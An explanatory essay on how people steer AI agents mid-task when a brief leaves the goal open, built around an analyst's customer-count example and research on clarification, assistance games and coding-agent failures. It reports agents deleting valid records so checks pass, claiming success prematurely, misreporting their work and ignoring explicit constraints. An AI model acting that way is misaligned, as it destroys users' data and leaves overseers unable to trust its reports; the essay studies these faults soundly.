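# Steering AI agents during a task to refine an underspecified goal

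## What it means to steer an agent during a task

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task through many actions, such as reading files, running commands or using websites. A person starts it with a brief, an instruction that is often only a sentence or two long. Many briefs leave the goal underspecified, meaning that several different results would fit the words but the person would accept only some of them. One response is to check the unfinished result now and then and steer the agent. Steering means changing a running task's direction through messages or edits that the person chooses to make.

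Suppose an analyst at a subscription company gives an agent access to the company's records and writes, "Clean up the customer table and tell me how many active customers we have." The agent returns a tidier table and a number. It counted customers who logged in recently, but the analyst meant customers who pay. This is a misunderstanding, because the agent pursued a different goal from the one the analyst had in mind. Several firms still appear twice under slightly different names, which is an omission, because the agent left out something the analyst wanted. The agent also deleted every row that failed a validation check, such as an automatic test for a well-formed email address, so that every check now passes. Some of those rows belonged to real customers with a typo in their address. This is over-optimisation, in which the agent pushes a stated measure or instruction so far that it damages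 what the person cares about. Duplicate firms raise the count and deleted rows lower it, so these errors can partly offset each other and the analyst may find the number believable.

### The agent loop

All three faults arise inside a simple cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model, called the harness, combines the brief, standing instructions and a list of tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a final message to the person or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model responds without requesting a tool call.

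Anthropic's developer guide *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which the task is to fix the failing tests in one file. The model first requests a test run, and three tests fail. It then requests the contents of the program file and the test file. On the third pass it requests an edit and another test run, in which all three tests pass. On the fourth it produces only a short report. In the analyst's case, the first pass might list the columns of the customer table. If one column holds the last log-in date and payments are in a different table, the prompt now contains an easy way to count "active" customers by log-in and nothing that points to payment. Later steps build on whatever the model does with this information.

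A turn is everything the agent does between one message from the person and the next. Bolin uses the word this way, while Anthropic's guide counts each pass through the loop as a separate turn. A turn in Bolin's sense can contain hundreds of tool calls. It ends with a message, but a coding agent's main output is often the code it has written or changed on the person's machine. An analyst who reads only the closing message sees the number the agent reports but doesn't learn that it deleted rows.

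A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. The window has to hold the brief, the standing instructions, every tool call and result, and the model's own output. The history grows with each pass, and a long task can fill the window. Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the history with a shorter list of items. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost. Anthropic advises users to keep lasting rules in a separate file, which the harness includes in every request. Performance also degrades as the window fills, according to Anthropic's *Best practices*.

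*KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes a different method, used in an open-source agent. When the context window runs out, the agent writes a chronological account of its actions, and a new session starts from that account. Sen reports that a plain instruction to summarise led to poor continuations, though this comes from experience building the system, not from a measured comparison. With either method, the model may spend the late steps of a long task working from a paraphrase of the brief, which can drop a proviso such as "don't delete anything without telling me".

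### Why a brief leaves the goal open

The simplest reason is that the person left something unsaid. The analyst takes "active" to mean paying, because everyone in the department uses the word that way. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, define underspecification as the omission of essential requirements from a prompt, which leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. They measured how often models fill such gaps unaided. For three tasks (explaining code, advising on trips and describing products), they collected 60 plausible requirements, wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements, and checked the outputs against both halves. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements but only 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in some circumstances,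 such as a warning about the weather.

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. The stronger ones guessed more, so the average is probably higher now. The gap between kinds of requirement seems more likely to last, because a model can find a local convention such as "active means paying" only if someone has written it down where the agent looks. Stating everything in advance also has a drawback, since performance in the experiments fell by as much as 19% as prompts included more requirements. Yang and colleagues focus on developers, whose prompts must serve many users and situations. They consider the problem less serious for a person with a single task, who needs only one satisfactory response at some point in the conversation, and steering depends on that flexibility.

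Sometimes the person has not yet decided what they want. One of the analyst's firms has three regional offices, each with its own contract, and the analyst has never considered whether to count it as one customer or three. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes intents that a user has but has not expressed from intents that the user has not yet formed. In its example, a user asks for a personal essay, finds the draft's tone wrong and cannot say what tone would be better when the assistant asks. A highly emotional draft is too much, and a toned-down one is too distant. The user realises only after several more exchanges that the essay should be emotionally restrained but still personally revealing.

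Kim and colleagues put this into a small formal model. Let *I*ₜ be the set of requirements that the person has formed by exchange *t*, and *R*(*I*ₜ) the set of refinements that the person has not formed but would adopt on meeting them. The assistant's response *r*ₜ then changes the set as follows:

*I*ₜ₊₁ = *I*ₜ ∪ { *I*′ ∈ *R*(*I*ₜ) : φ(*r*ₜ, *I*′) = 1 }

The function φ equals 1 if the response asks directly about the refinement or shows it in a concrete draft, and 0 otherwise. The person can express only what is already in *I*ₜ. For example, someone who wants a poem about a pet but has not yet realised that the pet should be a cat can't answer "what type of pet?", but will recognise that a cat is right on seeing a draft with one in it. Similarly, the analyst may be unable to answer "How should I define a customer?" but may immediately be able to answer "Do three offices of one firm count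 as one customer?"

Kim and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated user, a model that plays the person. They prompted two models to help the user discover intents. A Llama model responded mainly with clarifying questions, and its score for intents discovered in a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. A Qwen model offered concrete options, and its score in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. However, Kim and colleagues had built the simulated user so that it could not state an undiscovered intent, so the result illustrates their account more than it tests it. They also assume that people never abandon a requirement once they have formed it, and that the assistant only uncovers leanings they already have. A real analyst might change course, or might adopt a definition of "customer" simply because the agent proposed it.

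People recognise other requirements only when they see a result. The analyst could not have listed in advance which faulty rows to keep, but would know immediately that something was wrong on finding a large client among the deleted rows. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) documents this in people grading a language model's outputs. They needed criteria to grade, but could only arrive at those criteria by grading and explaining why bad outputs were bad. The study calls the resulting changes criteria drift. One participant could refine a criterion only after grading several outputs. This is not sharply distinct from indecision. The essay writer had not decided on a tone, and the two failed drafts helped more than any description of the options would have.

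### Who starts the exchange, and when

Steering is one of several ways a person can influence what an agent does, and most products offer more than one. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues sort exchanges between people and agents by when they happen. Before acting, the agent may need permission. During an action, the person may want to follow its progress and intervene. Afterwards, the person has to check whether the agent achieved the goal. Sorting the exchanges by who starts them as well gives four cases.

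| Exchange | Who starts it | When | In the customer-table task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | The person | At any point while the work is unfinished | The analyst sees a query on log-in dates and writes that "active" means paying |
| Approval | The agent or its harness | Before a single action | The harness holds the deletion until the analyst allows or refuses it |
| Clarifying question | The agent | When the model produces a question about what the person wants | The agent asks whether "active" refers to log-ins or payments |
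| Final review | The agent, by reporting that it has finished | After the last action | The analyst checks the number and the table |

Approval suits actions that are costly or hard to undo. Bansal and colleagues describe an agent that manages storage on a server and deletes files it has classed as obsolete, including project documents the user had meant to review first. The analyst's deleted rows are a similar case. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that the user can undo the edit, but these copies don't cover actions on remote systems such as databases. In its manual mode, it asks before file edits and shell commands. Recent versions start in a different mode, in which a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. Approval would give the analyst a chance to stop the deletion, but it would do little to prevent the misunderstanding,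 because counting recent log-ins is harmless and anyone would allow it.

Clarifying questions also start with the agent. Sen's agent has a tool that pauses the work until the person replies, and in Codex a turn may end in a question. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes how agents can pause for feedback at set checkpoints or when something blocks them. In each case, the person learns of a problem only if the model or the harness flags it. The agent that counted log-ins may have had no sign that the meaning of "active" was in doubt.

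To steer an agent, a person must first notice a problem, usually during a check-in, when they inspect unfinished work. They then send a correction, a message describing what is wrong, missing or excessive in the work so far. They can send it between turns or, in many current agents, while a turn is still running. Between turns, a correction counts as steering rather than final review if the person considers the task unfinished. Bolin gives the example of a user who receives a finished diagram and replies that it lacks the bike shed. The agent treated the diagram as complete, but the user is steering if they regard it as a draft. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* similarly treats ordinary use of Claude Code as a series of loops in which the person directs each turn.

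Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a corresponding property of the agent, steerability. They propose measuring it by comparing the path an agent takes after an intervention with the path the person intended, averaged over interventions. These interventions can also come at confirmation prompts, so their definition covers approval too. They distinguish steerability from task alignment, which is how well the agent's understanding of the task matches the person's. When a goal is underspecified, a single correction often affects both. For example, when the analyst says "active means paying", the agent learns what the analyst meant and also changes which query it runs next.

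People disagree about which of these exchanges to rely on most when a goal is underspecified. Anthropic's own advice to users includes both interrupting the agent to redirect it and delegating to it as one would to a capable colleague. Some, including Wang and colleagues, think the person should redirect the agent as the task unfolds. Others favour early delegation, in which the person hands over the whole task at the start and judges only the finished result. A third position is that the agent should recognise where the goal is unclear and ask the person to clarify it.

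## The case for refining the goal while the work is under way

The analyst couldn't have said in the brief whether a firm with three regional offices counts as one customer or three without knowing that the table contained such firms. Finding that out means going through the records, which is the job the analyst gave the agent. The main argument for steering is that the work itself produces some of the information people need to say what they want. Some requirements don't exist until the person sees partial work, so even a longer brief couldn't have included them.

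That alone doesn't show that the person should look before the agent has finished. A finished count would also reveal the three offices, and the analyst could then ask for a new one. Supporters of steering must also show that finding a requirement late means more rework, because later steps build on earlier ones. How much this matters depends on the task. Waiting does little harm if the agent can produce a fresh count in a minute, but much more if it has already built six reports on the wrong count. Most writing on the subject defends the claim about knowledge and assumes the one about rework.

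### Problems that people define by solving them

The idea is much older than AI agents. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, argued that planners cannot first define a social problem and then solve it. A planner who wants to reduce poverty has to decide whether it comes from a weak economy, a lack of skills, poor health or something else, and each answer points to a remedy. What the planner needs to know about the problem therefore depends on which solutions they have in mind. Rittel and Webber called such problems "wicked". They also thought that planners could not experiment freely, since nobody can build a motorway to see how it works and then easily take it away. Someone steering an agent has more freedom to experiment, because they can throw away a draft and so can easily try something out to learn what they want, except where the agent's actions are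 hard to undo.

Schön's *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) describes the same process in individual professionals. In one case, an architecture teacher helps a student who cannot fit a school building to a sloping site. The teacher sketches a layout, notices consequences he had not planned, keeps the ones he likes and draws again. Schön called this reflection-in-action. Unlike the architect, who sees every line because he draws it, someone working with an agent sees only what they choose to inspect.

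Psychologists have questioned whether people have settled preferences. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small win and the other with a small chance of a larger win. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. If they had been reporting a stored preference, their choices and prices should have agreed. Later researchers concluded that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. *Problem Solving Through Human–AI Preference-based Cooperation* (Dutta, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar assumption from multi-criteria decision aiding, a branch of operations research in which an adviser helps someone develop their preferences during the decision. The psychological finding also raises a concern about steering, since an agent's draft may shape the goal as well as reveal it.

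The most direct evidence involving language models is the criteria drift reported in *Who Validates the Validators?*, where people changed their criteria as they judged outputs. Nine practitioners judged how well GPT-3.5 Turbo had extracted the names of well-known people and things from 100 tweets. Five of them added criteria when they met a kind of bad output they had not imagined, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants first failed any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most entities were proper nouns.

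The first form fits well with the case for steering. The second is harder to interpret, because the participants may have learned that their rule was too strict or may have lowered their standards to match what the model could do. The study had nine participants, each in one short session, so it can show that drift happens among people who build such systems, but not how common it is or whether the later criteria were better.

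### Who defends the position now

Wang and colleagues give formulas for four properties of a coding agent, and two of them, task alignment and steerability, bear directly on this argument. For task alignment, let *z*ₕ be the specification that the person intends and *z*₍c₎ the one that the agent infers. Alignment is the similarity between them:

*G* = sim(*z*ₕ, *z*₍c₎)

In the formula for steerability, *τ*′ stands for the agent's actions after an intervention, *τ*\* for the ones the person wanted, and E for the average over interventions:

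*S* = E[sim(*τ*′, *τ*\*)]

The interventions take place at control points, where the work could go in several directions. In the analyst's task, one control point is when the agent chooses which column to count. Wang and colleagues think an agent should recognise these points and show them to the person, who can then choose a direction and leave the small steps to the agent.

The formula for task alignment needs a fixed *z*ₕ, which Wang and colleagues suggest obtaining from human annotation. If the analyst has no view yet about regional offices, an annotator has nothing to write down on that point. The measure therefore suits a goal that the person knows but has not stated. If the person is still forming the goal, *z*ₕ would have to change as the goal does.

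Wang and colleagues' evidence that agents need more direction comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents try to fix real software issues and are graded on whether their code passes a set of tests. They took fixes that had passed and asked two language models to compare each one with the reference solution. One model found a difference in how the software would behave in 66% of cases, the other in 62%, and both found one in 57%. Roughly 20% of the fixes lacked something that the reference solution included. Differences were more common in fixes from newer models, even though those models do better on the tests. An agent can therefore pass every test and still make choices that the person might have had an opinion about, though these are not necessarily mistakes, since an issue may allow several good solutions.

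Wang and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that agents will soon do all the coding, so research on how people work with them will soon be obsolete. They reply that human effort would move from writing code to specifying and evaluating it, because many decisions depend on personal taste or on knowledge that only one person or organisation has. This is convincing, but it shows only that the information must come from people, who could supply it in a better brief or by answering a question, without watching the work. The second objection is that studies with human participants cost too much. Wang and colleagues suggest simulated users and data from ordinary use as cheaper substitutes, which addresses research budgets but not whether steering is worth the user's time.

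The third objection is that researchers should improve capabilities first and leave interaction to product teams. Wang and colleagues reply that training for solo performance will produce agents that are good at working alone. They compare this with the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, when training on human preferences turned a research model into a useful conversational partner. They also call human involvement "not a stopgap, but intrinsically necessary", though they present this as an opinion and admit that they don't know whether the technology will end up fully autonomous.

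Dutta and colleagues go further and treat the goal as something the person and the agent build together. They represent it as a utility function *U*ₜ that scores possible solutions. The subscript *t* shows that the function changes during the work. Neither side knows this function, so the agent estimates it from the person's choices, comments and edits, and uses the estimate to look for a better solution. In their example, a user wants software that simulates a double pendulum. The agent offers two outline specifications. The user picks one, deletes two of its modules and adds another for error handling. The agent turns these actions into written preferences, such as one for a detailed modular design, and uses them to produce two new outlines. The agent moves on to diagrams, and then to code, only after the user has settled on an outline.

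Working from outline to code in this way makes early corrections easy, because the user can remove a module from the outline before anyone has written its code. Dutta and colleagues illustrate their framework with examples but don't test it against other ways of working. Their examples of agents failing come from GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, so they are weak evidence about current agents, but the argument about changing objectives doesn't depend on them.

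By contrast, Apodex (2026), the developer of an agent system for long tasks, formally describes a task as including an objective and a set of conditions for delivery, both of which stay fixed throughout the task. A message that clarifies priorities or methods belongs to the same task, while one that materially changes the objective starts a new task, which may reuse valid work from the old one. Keeping the objective and conditions fixed makes it possible to say what the agent was supposed to deliver and to check whether it did. But some messages don't clearly fit either category. When the analyst decides that three offices make one customer, that could be a clarification of "active customers" or a new objective, and the analyst had no earlier view that would settle which it was.

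### What experienced developers do

For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99. All had at least three years of professional experience. The title refers to "vibe coding", in which a person trusts the agent's code without carefully reviewing it. By contrast, nine of the 13 developers they observed carefully reviewed every change. Two had plans of more than 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six steps at a time. The typical participant asked for about two steps per prompt.

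The survey results also support refining the goal during the work. Twenty-eight respondents said agents were suitable for following a well-defined plan, and two disagreed. Only five thought agents could produce code in one attempt that needed no changes or checking, while 23 thought they could not. Nobody said that an agent could replace human decision-making.

These results are better evidence for close supervision than for discovering a goal through work. Huang and colleagues explain that developers often had predefined requirements and knew the code well, which left little room for exploration. The clearest signs of discovery come from smaller groups of respondents. Twelve found agents suitable for prototypes and seven for trying out alternatives, and nobody disagreed in either case. But seven said that agents did badly with vague or open-ended tasks, and nobody said they did well. The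 survey doesn't show that steering helped with those tasks, though an advocate of steering could argue that they are where an agent needs a person.

The agents date from the second half of 2025, and people may now hand over more than two steps at a time. Researchers invited GitHub users who had been active around AI projects to take the survey, so the respondents were probably enthusiasts. That makes their reluctance to hand over more work more striking, but it doesn't show that their caution led to better results.

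### Treating a correction as evidence

When a person steers an agent during a task, the agent has to work out what a short message implies about the rest of the task. Researchers have studied a formal version of this problem for about a decade. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and an agent, now usually called an assistance game. The person knows what they want, represented by a quantity *θ*, while the agent knows only how likely each possible value of *θ* is. At each step both of them act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward, which depends on *θ*. The agent therefore does well only by serving the person's goal, so it gains from learning what that goal is, and the person gains from teaching it.

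One of their examples shows why teaching can differ from doing the task well. A person and an agent make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth *θ* to the person and each staple 1 − *θ*. The person goes first and makes two items in any combination. The agent then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose *θ* is 0.52, so the person slightly prefers paperclips. Someone who ignored the agent would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The agent would conclude that the person prefers paperclips, but not by how much, and without other information it would make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth 1.00, a loss of 0.04, but the agent can infer that the preference is weak and make 50 of each, worth 50, a gain of 3.2.

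Steering works the same way. An analyst who spots one wrongly deleted customer can fix that row fastest by restoring it by hand. Telling the agent "this is a real customer with a typo in the address" takes longer but gives it information about all the other rows.

The brief is evidence too. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, consider an engineer who writes a reward function, a formula that scores a robot's behaviour. The engineer wants the robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Nothing in the formula concerns lava, because there was none where the engineer expected the robot to go. A robot that takes the formula literally may drive straight through lava when it meets some. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot ask which true goals would have led a sensible engineer to write this formula for the places they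 had in mind:

P(formula | true goal) ∝ exp(*β* × *V*)

Here *V* is how well the formula's behaviour would have served the true goal in those places, and *β* is how good the robot assumes the engineer is at writing formulas. In a world without lava, *V* is the same whether or not the true goal includes avoiding lava, so the robot cannot infer from the formula which goal the engineer has. In a simulated grid world, robots that combined this reasoning with cautious planning avoided the lava.

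Similar reasoning applies to the analyst's validation checks. If the analyst assumed that every failing row was junk, "make the checks pass" would have been a sensible instruction whether or not they cared about keeping real customers whose records had typos. The agent therefore shouldn't treat the instruction as permission to delete those records. A cautious agent would move the failing rows to a separate table, which the analyst could accept in either case.

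### One correction, worked through

Suppose the agent initially assigns a probability of 0.6 to "active" meaning having logged in recently, 0.3 to it meaning paying, and 0.1 to it meaning both. It produces a list based on the first reading, and the analyst replies, "Free trials should not be in here."

The agent now estimates how likely this message would be under each reading. An analyst who meant recent log-ins would have little reason to object to people on free trials, who log in like anyone else, so the agent puts the chance at 0.05. An analyst who meant paying customers would probably object, so the agent puts the chance at 0.8. It gives the third reading the same chance. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching likelihood, then divides each product by their sum, which is 0.35.

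| Reading of "active" | Before | Likelihood of the message | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged in recently | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | about 9% |
| Paying | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | about 69% |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | about 23% |

The seven-word correction has turned the most likely reading into the least likely. "Paying" is still three times as likely as "both", as it was before, because the two readings predicted the correction equally well. The agent can't tell them apart until the analyst reacts to a firm that pays but hasn't logged in for months. An agent that treats the correction as a complete definition of "active" is assuming more than the correction established.

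Silence is also evidence, but usually weaker. Go back to the moment when the agent is counting recent log-ins, and suppose that the analyst says nothing. If the reading is right, the analyst has no reason to object. If it is wrong, the analyst might still say nothing because they missed the error. Let *p* be the agent's starting confidence and *d* the chance that the analyst would notice an error and say so. After silence, the agent's confidence should be:

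*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

With *p* at 0.6 and *d* at 0.5, this gives 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. One complaint lowered the probability of the first reading from 60% to 9%, while one silence raises it only to 75%. If nobody is looking, as may happen when the agent works overnight, *d* is 0 and the probability stays at 60%, so the agent learns nothing from the silence about whether it is on the right track.

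Repeated silence strengthens the evidence only if each check-in gives the analyst a new chance to notice the error. Two independent check-ins would raise the figure to about 86%. But an analyst who found the count believable the first time will probably find it believable again, so the second silence adds much less evidence. The agent also has to guess *d*, since it often cannot tell whether the analyst has read the list.

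Current language-model agents do not normally carry out this calculation. They respond to the text of a correction, and the arithmetic is a standard for judging whether the response is reasonable. However, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to play an assistance game in a version of Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan of the house. Each correct block placed or removed earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, so the assistant has to infer the plan from what the person builds. In one case, the assistant made the walls too high. When the person broke a single block, the assistant removed the other blocks at that height.

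The assistant cut a simulated builder's actions from about 200 to 158 and raised the share of the house completed from about 71% to 80%. An assistant trained by a standard reinforcement learning method did not help. It lost points for wrong blocks and could not tell which blocks were right, so it learned to build almost nothing. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than without one. These results are good evidence that an agent can generalise from a small correction. However, the players could see the plan from the start, so the experiment did not involve anyone discovering what they wanted.

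### When the person is still finding out

The formal work on assistance has the same gap. In the 2016 game, the person knows *θ*, which never changes. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) likewise assumes that the designer knows the true reward "implicitly". These models fit an analyst who means "paying" and hasn't said so, but they don't fit the same analyst on the question of regional offices, where there is nothing yet to infer.

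*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person who is still learning how good their options are. The name comes from a standard problem in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round the person asks for one option, the agent decides which option to provide, and the person finds out how good it was. The agent sees what the person asks for but never how much they liked the result.

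They prove that it can be a mistake to treat such a person as someone who already knows what they want. For example, the analyst might try a new layout for a weekly report, dislike it because the data happens to be messy that week, and go back to the familiar one. The analyst's requests then look like a settled preference, although they rest on a single unlucky trial. An agent that always supplies the most requested layout will keep supplying the old one, so the analyst never sees the new layout in an ordinary week and never learns that it is better.

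Chan and colleagues show that an agent can avoid this trap by occasionally providing options the person didn't ask for, and doing so less often over time. This works as long as the person most often asks for whatever has gone best so far. They also found that people who choose well on their own aren't always the easiest to help. In a version where each result is either good or bad, someone who repeats an option after a good result and switches after a bad one does rather poorly alone. But with the right agent, the pair can do as well as anyone could, because the agent can tell from each request how the last result went. For steering, this suggests that a plain reaction to every draft may help the agent more than a considered verdict on a few. These results come from proofs and simulations, and real people behave less regularly.

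*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a deeper objection to the whole approach. It argues that if some values cannot be compared on a common scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, then the "true utility function" that an assistance game tries to estimate does not exist. It also objects to inferring how an AI system should behave from how people do behave. The first objection matters little for a customer count, which the analyst will either accept or reject. It matters more for a personal essay, where the writer may have no fixed rate at which to trade honesty against privacy. The second applies even to the count, because an analyst may let an error pass out of tiredness rather than approval.

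### Where the argument fails

Steering adds little if the person settled the goal before the work began. Dutta and colleagues exclude games like chess and Go from their framework because anyone can write down the objective in full and a computer can check the result. If the analyst's company has a written definition of "active customer" that it uses every quarter, one line in the brief is enough. The analyst may still want to look for mistakes during the work, but that is supervision, which needs a justification other than an unsettled goal.

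Inconsistent corrections cause a different problem. The worked update assumed that an analyst who meant recent log-ins would almost never object to free trials. Suppose instead that this analyst is careless and would object 40% of the time. The same message then leaves the log-in reading at about 43%, the same as "paying". An agent that expects a careful analyst will put it at 9% and change course far too confidently. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, one participant twice gave an output a bad grade without thinking it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Anyone inferring that person's criteria from the grades would have got them wrong.

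Inconsistency is especially troublesome here because it is hard to distinguish from a changing goal. If the analyst says on Monday that three offices count as one customer and on Wednesday that they count as three, the second message may be a slip or a change of mind. The agent should weigh both messages together if it is a slip, but discard the first if it is a change of mind. According to the case for steering, people do change their minds during the work, so an agent cannot safely assume either explanation.

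The calculation also fails if the agent's list of readings omits the true one. Bayes' rule divides probability among the readings on the list, and a reading that starts with zero probability can never gain any. Something similar happened to several participants in *Who Validates the Validators?* Their tool wrote several automatic checks for each criterion and kept the one that agreed best with their grades. One participant wanted the model to ignore hashtags altogether, so that "#Nike" in a tweet would not produce an entry for Nike. Another wanted the entry without the hash symbol. Both received a check that tested only for the symbol, which suited only the second participant. More grades could not fix this, because every check the tool had written was based on the same misunderstanding.

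For the analyst, the missing reading might be "paying and has not given notice to cancel". After the message about free trials, the agent is 69% confident in "paying". The analyst then writes, "Why is this firm here? They've cancelled." Suppose this message has a probability of only 0.02 under each of the three readings on the list. Because the likelihoods are equal, the percentages don't change. The message's low probability under every reading suggests that the list is incomplete, but an agent that only compares its readings with each other will miss this. If the agent had reserved 5% for a reading it had not thought of, and the message had a probability of 0.30 under that reading, the 5% would rise to about 44%. A language model has an advantage here over a tool that learns only from grades, because it can infer the missing reading directly from the analyst's words.

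## What the person watches for: misunderstanding, omission and over-optimisation

A person can correct an agent only after noticing that something is wrong. The three faults in the customer table appear in different places, so the analyst has to look for each one differently. The analyst can catch the misunderstanding by reading which columns the agent uses. The omission is a step the agent never took, so there is nothing to read. The over-optimisation makes the table look better than it should, so the analyst will find it only by asking how the table got so clean.

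### Misunderstanding

A misunderstanding often begins with a reasonable reading of a vague request. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 27% of these, the agent had acted on a wrong reading of the request, and in 44% of those cases the request had left out something important. One developer asked, "could we paginate?", and the agent built a page that loads more items as the reader scrolls. When the developer asked how to reach the next page, the agent replied that there was no need to navigate manually.

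An agent can misread the data as well as the request. In another 12% of episodes, the agent misunderstood how the project worked, most often because it acted before gathering enough information. In one session, a build failed because of warnings in certain files. The agent claimed those files didn't exist and blamed an old configuration, but the developer ran the build again and got the same errors. The analyst's agent similarly settled on log-in dates without opening the payments table.

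The analyst has several chances to notice this early. If the plan includes "filter customers by last log-in date", the analyst can object before the agent counts anything. The action log would show queries on log-ins and none on payments. A partial list of customers might include a firm that cancelled last spring but still has someone logging in. Each step the agent takes is competent in itself, so the analyst should look for choices they would have made differently, as well as for mistakes. If there is no plan to read, the analyst can ask, "In one sentence, what are you counting as an active customer?"

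The fault is harder to see at a final review. The closing message might be "You have 4,210 active customers", which uses the analyst's own phrase for something the analyst didn't mean. The query ran without errors, and the number is close to what the analyst expected.

An early correction can be short: "'Active' means the customer paid in the last billing period. Use the payments table." A late one must also cover the work that used the wrong count. Suppose the agent has already drawn a chart by region, archived the "inactive" customers and written a paragraph on why the number fell. Redoing the count won't fix any of these, and the archive now contains paying customers who rarely log in. The analyst could write: "You counted log-ins, but 'active' means the customer paid in the last billing period. Redo the count from the payments table. Then list everything that used the old count, including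 the archive, and tell me how you'll fix each one."

In both messages, the person identifies the wrong reading and the right one. "That's not what I meant" would only rule out the wrong reading, and the agent would have to guess again. Wang and colleagues describe a "clarification spiral" in which an agent starts building on wrong assumptions, the user rejects the result and adds more requests, and new misunderstandings follow.

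### Omission

Some omissions come from conventions that nobody wrote down. Everyone in the analyst's department knows that "Acme Ltd" and "ACME Limited" are one customer, so the analyst didn't think to ask the agent to merge duplicates. Other omissions occur when the agent drops a requirement that the person stated earlier, perhaps an hour before.

Forgetting seems to explain few failures of the second kind. Tang and colleagues attribute only 4% of episodes to lost context, which can happen when a long task pushes early instructions out of the context window. In such cases, an agent might go back to an old visual style or delete a file that the developer had asked it to keep. The most common complaint, in 38% of episodes, was that the agent had violated an explicit constraint. They attributed about 74% of these violations to the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received.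 Not all of the violations were omissions, since some agents did things the developer had forbidden. The split between causes is uncertain, because the labelling model's choice of cause matched that of human experts only 72% of the time, and a chat log doesn't show exactly what was in the agent's context. Still, the figures suggest that keeping rules in a permanent file, as Anthropic advises, will prevent only some of these failures, so the person also has to check that the agent followed the rules.

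An omission is harder to see than an error. A reader can find a misspelt name by reading it, but to find a missing step they must compare the work against their own list of what should be there. A requirement they haven't yet formed won't be on that list. People also seem to be worse at learning from absences. In *The Feature-Positive Effect in Adult Human Subjects* (1980), Newman, Wolff and Hearst found that people discovered a rule much more easily when the correct pattern contained a distinguishing symbol than when it lacked one.

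The agent's report can make the problem worse. In 23% of episodes, Tang and colleagues found that the agent had misreported its work, usually by claiming success too early. In more than a quarter of these, the agent had also violated a constraint that it reported meeting. One developer asked an agent to recheck every item of a task, and the agent replied that all ten were complete. When the developer tried the feature, it failed because the database lacked a column. An analyst who reads "Cleaned and standardised customer names" may similarly assume that the agent merged the duplicates.

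The best early check is to look in the plan for a step that deals with each requirement in the brief. In the action log, the analyst can look for searches the agent should have run, such as one for similar company names. Sorting a partial result alphabetically also helps. Two entries for one firm might start thousands of rows apart, but sorting puts them next to each other, so the analyst can see the omission.

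The analyst can also check for omissions by telling the agent, "List everything I've asked for. For each item, show me where you did it, or say that you haven't." Asking where is important because an agent that mistakenly treats the task as finished will answer "yes" to "Did you do everything?" The list covers only stated requirements, so it won't reveal that the agent missed a convention the analyst never mentioned.

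When the agent has missed an unstated convention, the analyst should give it an example and a rule: "'Acme Ltd' and 'ACME Limited' are the same customer. Merge records when the company registration numbers match. If only the names are similar, list them for me instead." Given only the example, the agent might fix just Acme, or merge two unrelated firms with similar names.

When the agent has dropped a requirement, referring to the original message helps: "At the start I asked you to tell me before deleting anything, and you've deleted rows since then. Restore them and show me the list. This applies for the rest of the task." The reference makes clear that the rule applied all along, so the agent should also check what it has done since then.

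### Over-optimisation

The analyst's third problem is an example of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A measure normally tracks a goal because the things that raise one also raise the other. Someone who tries hard enough to raise the measure will also find ways that don't help the goal.

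Suppose the customer table has 10,000 rows and 400 of them fail the validation check, so the pass rate is 96%. Of the 400, 300 are junk and 100 belong to real customers with a typo in their address. If the agent deletes the junk, the pass rate rises to about 99% and the table is better. To reach 100%, the agent can either repair the other 100 rows, leaving 9,700 in the table, or delete them, leaving 9,600. The pass rate is 100% either way, and deleting is easier. The pass rate is a good guide up to about 99%, but beyond that it doesn't show whether the agent repaired the customers' records or deleted them.

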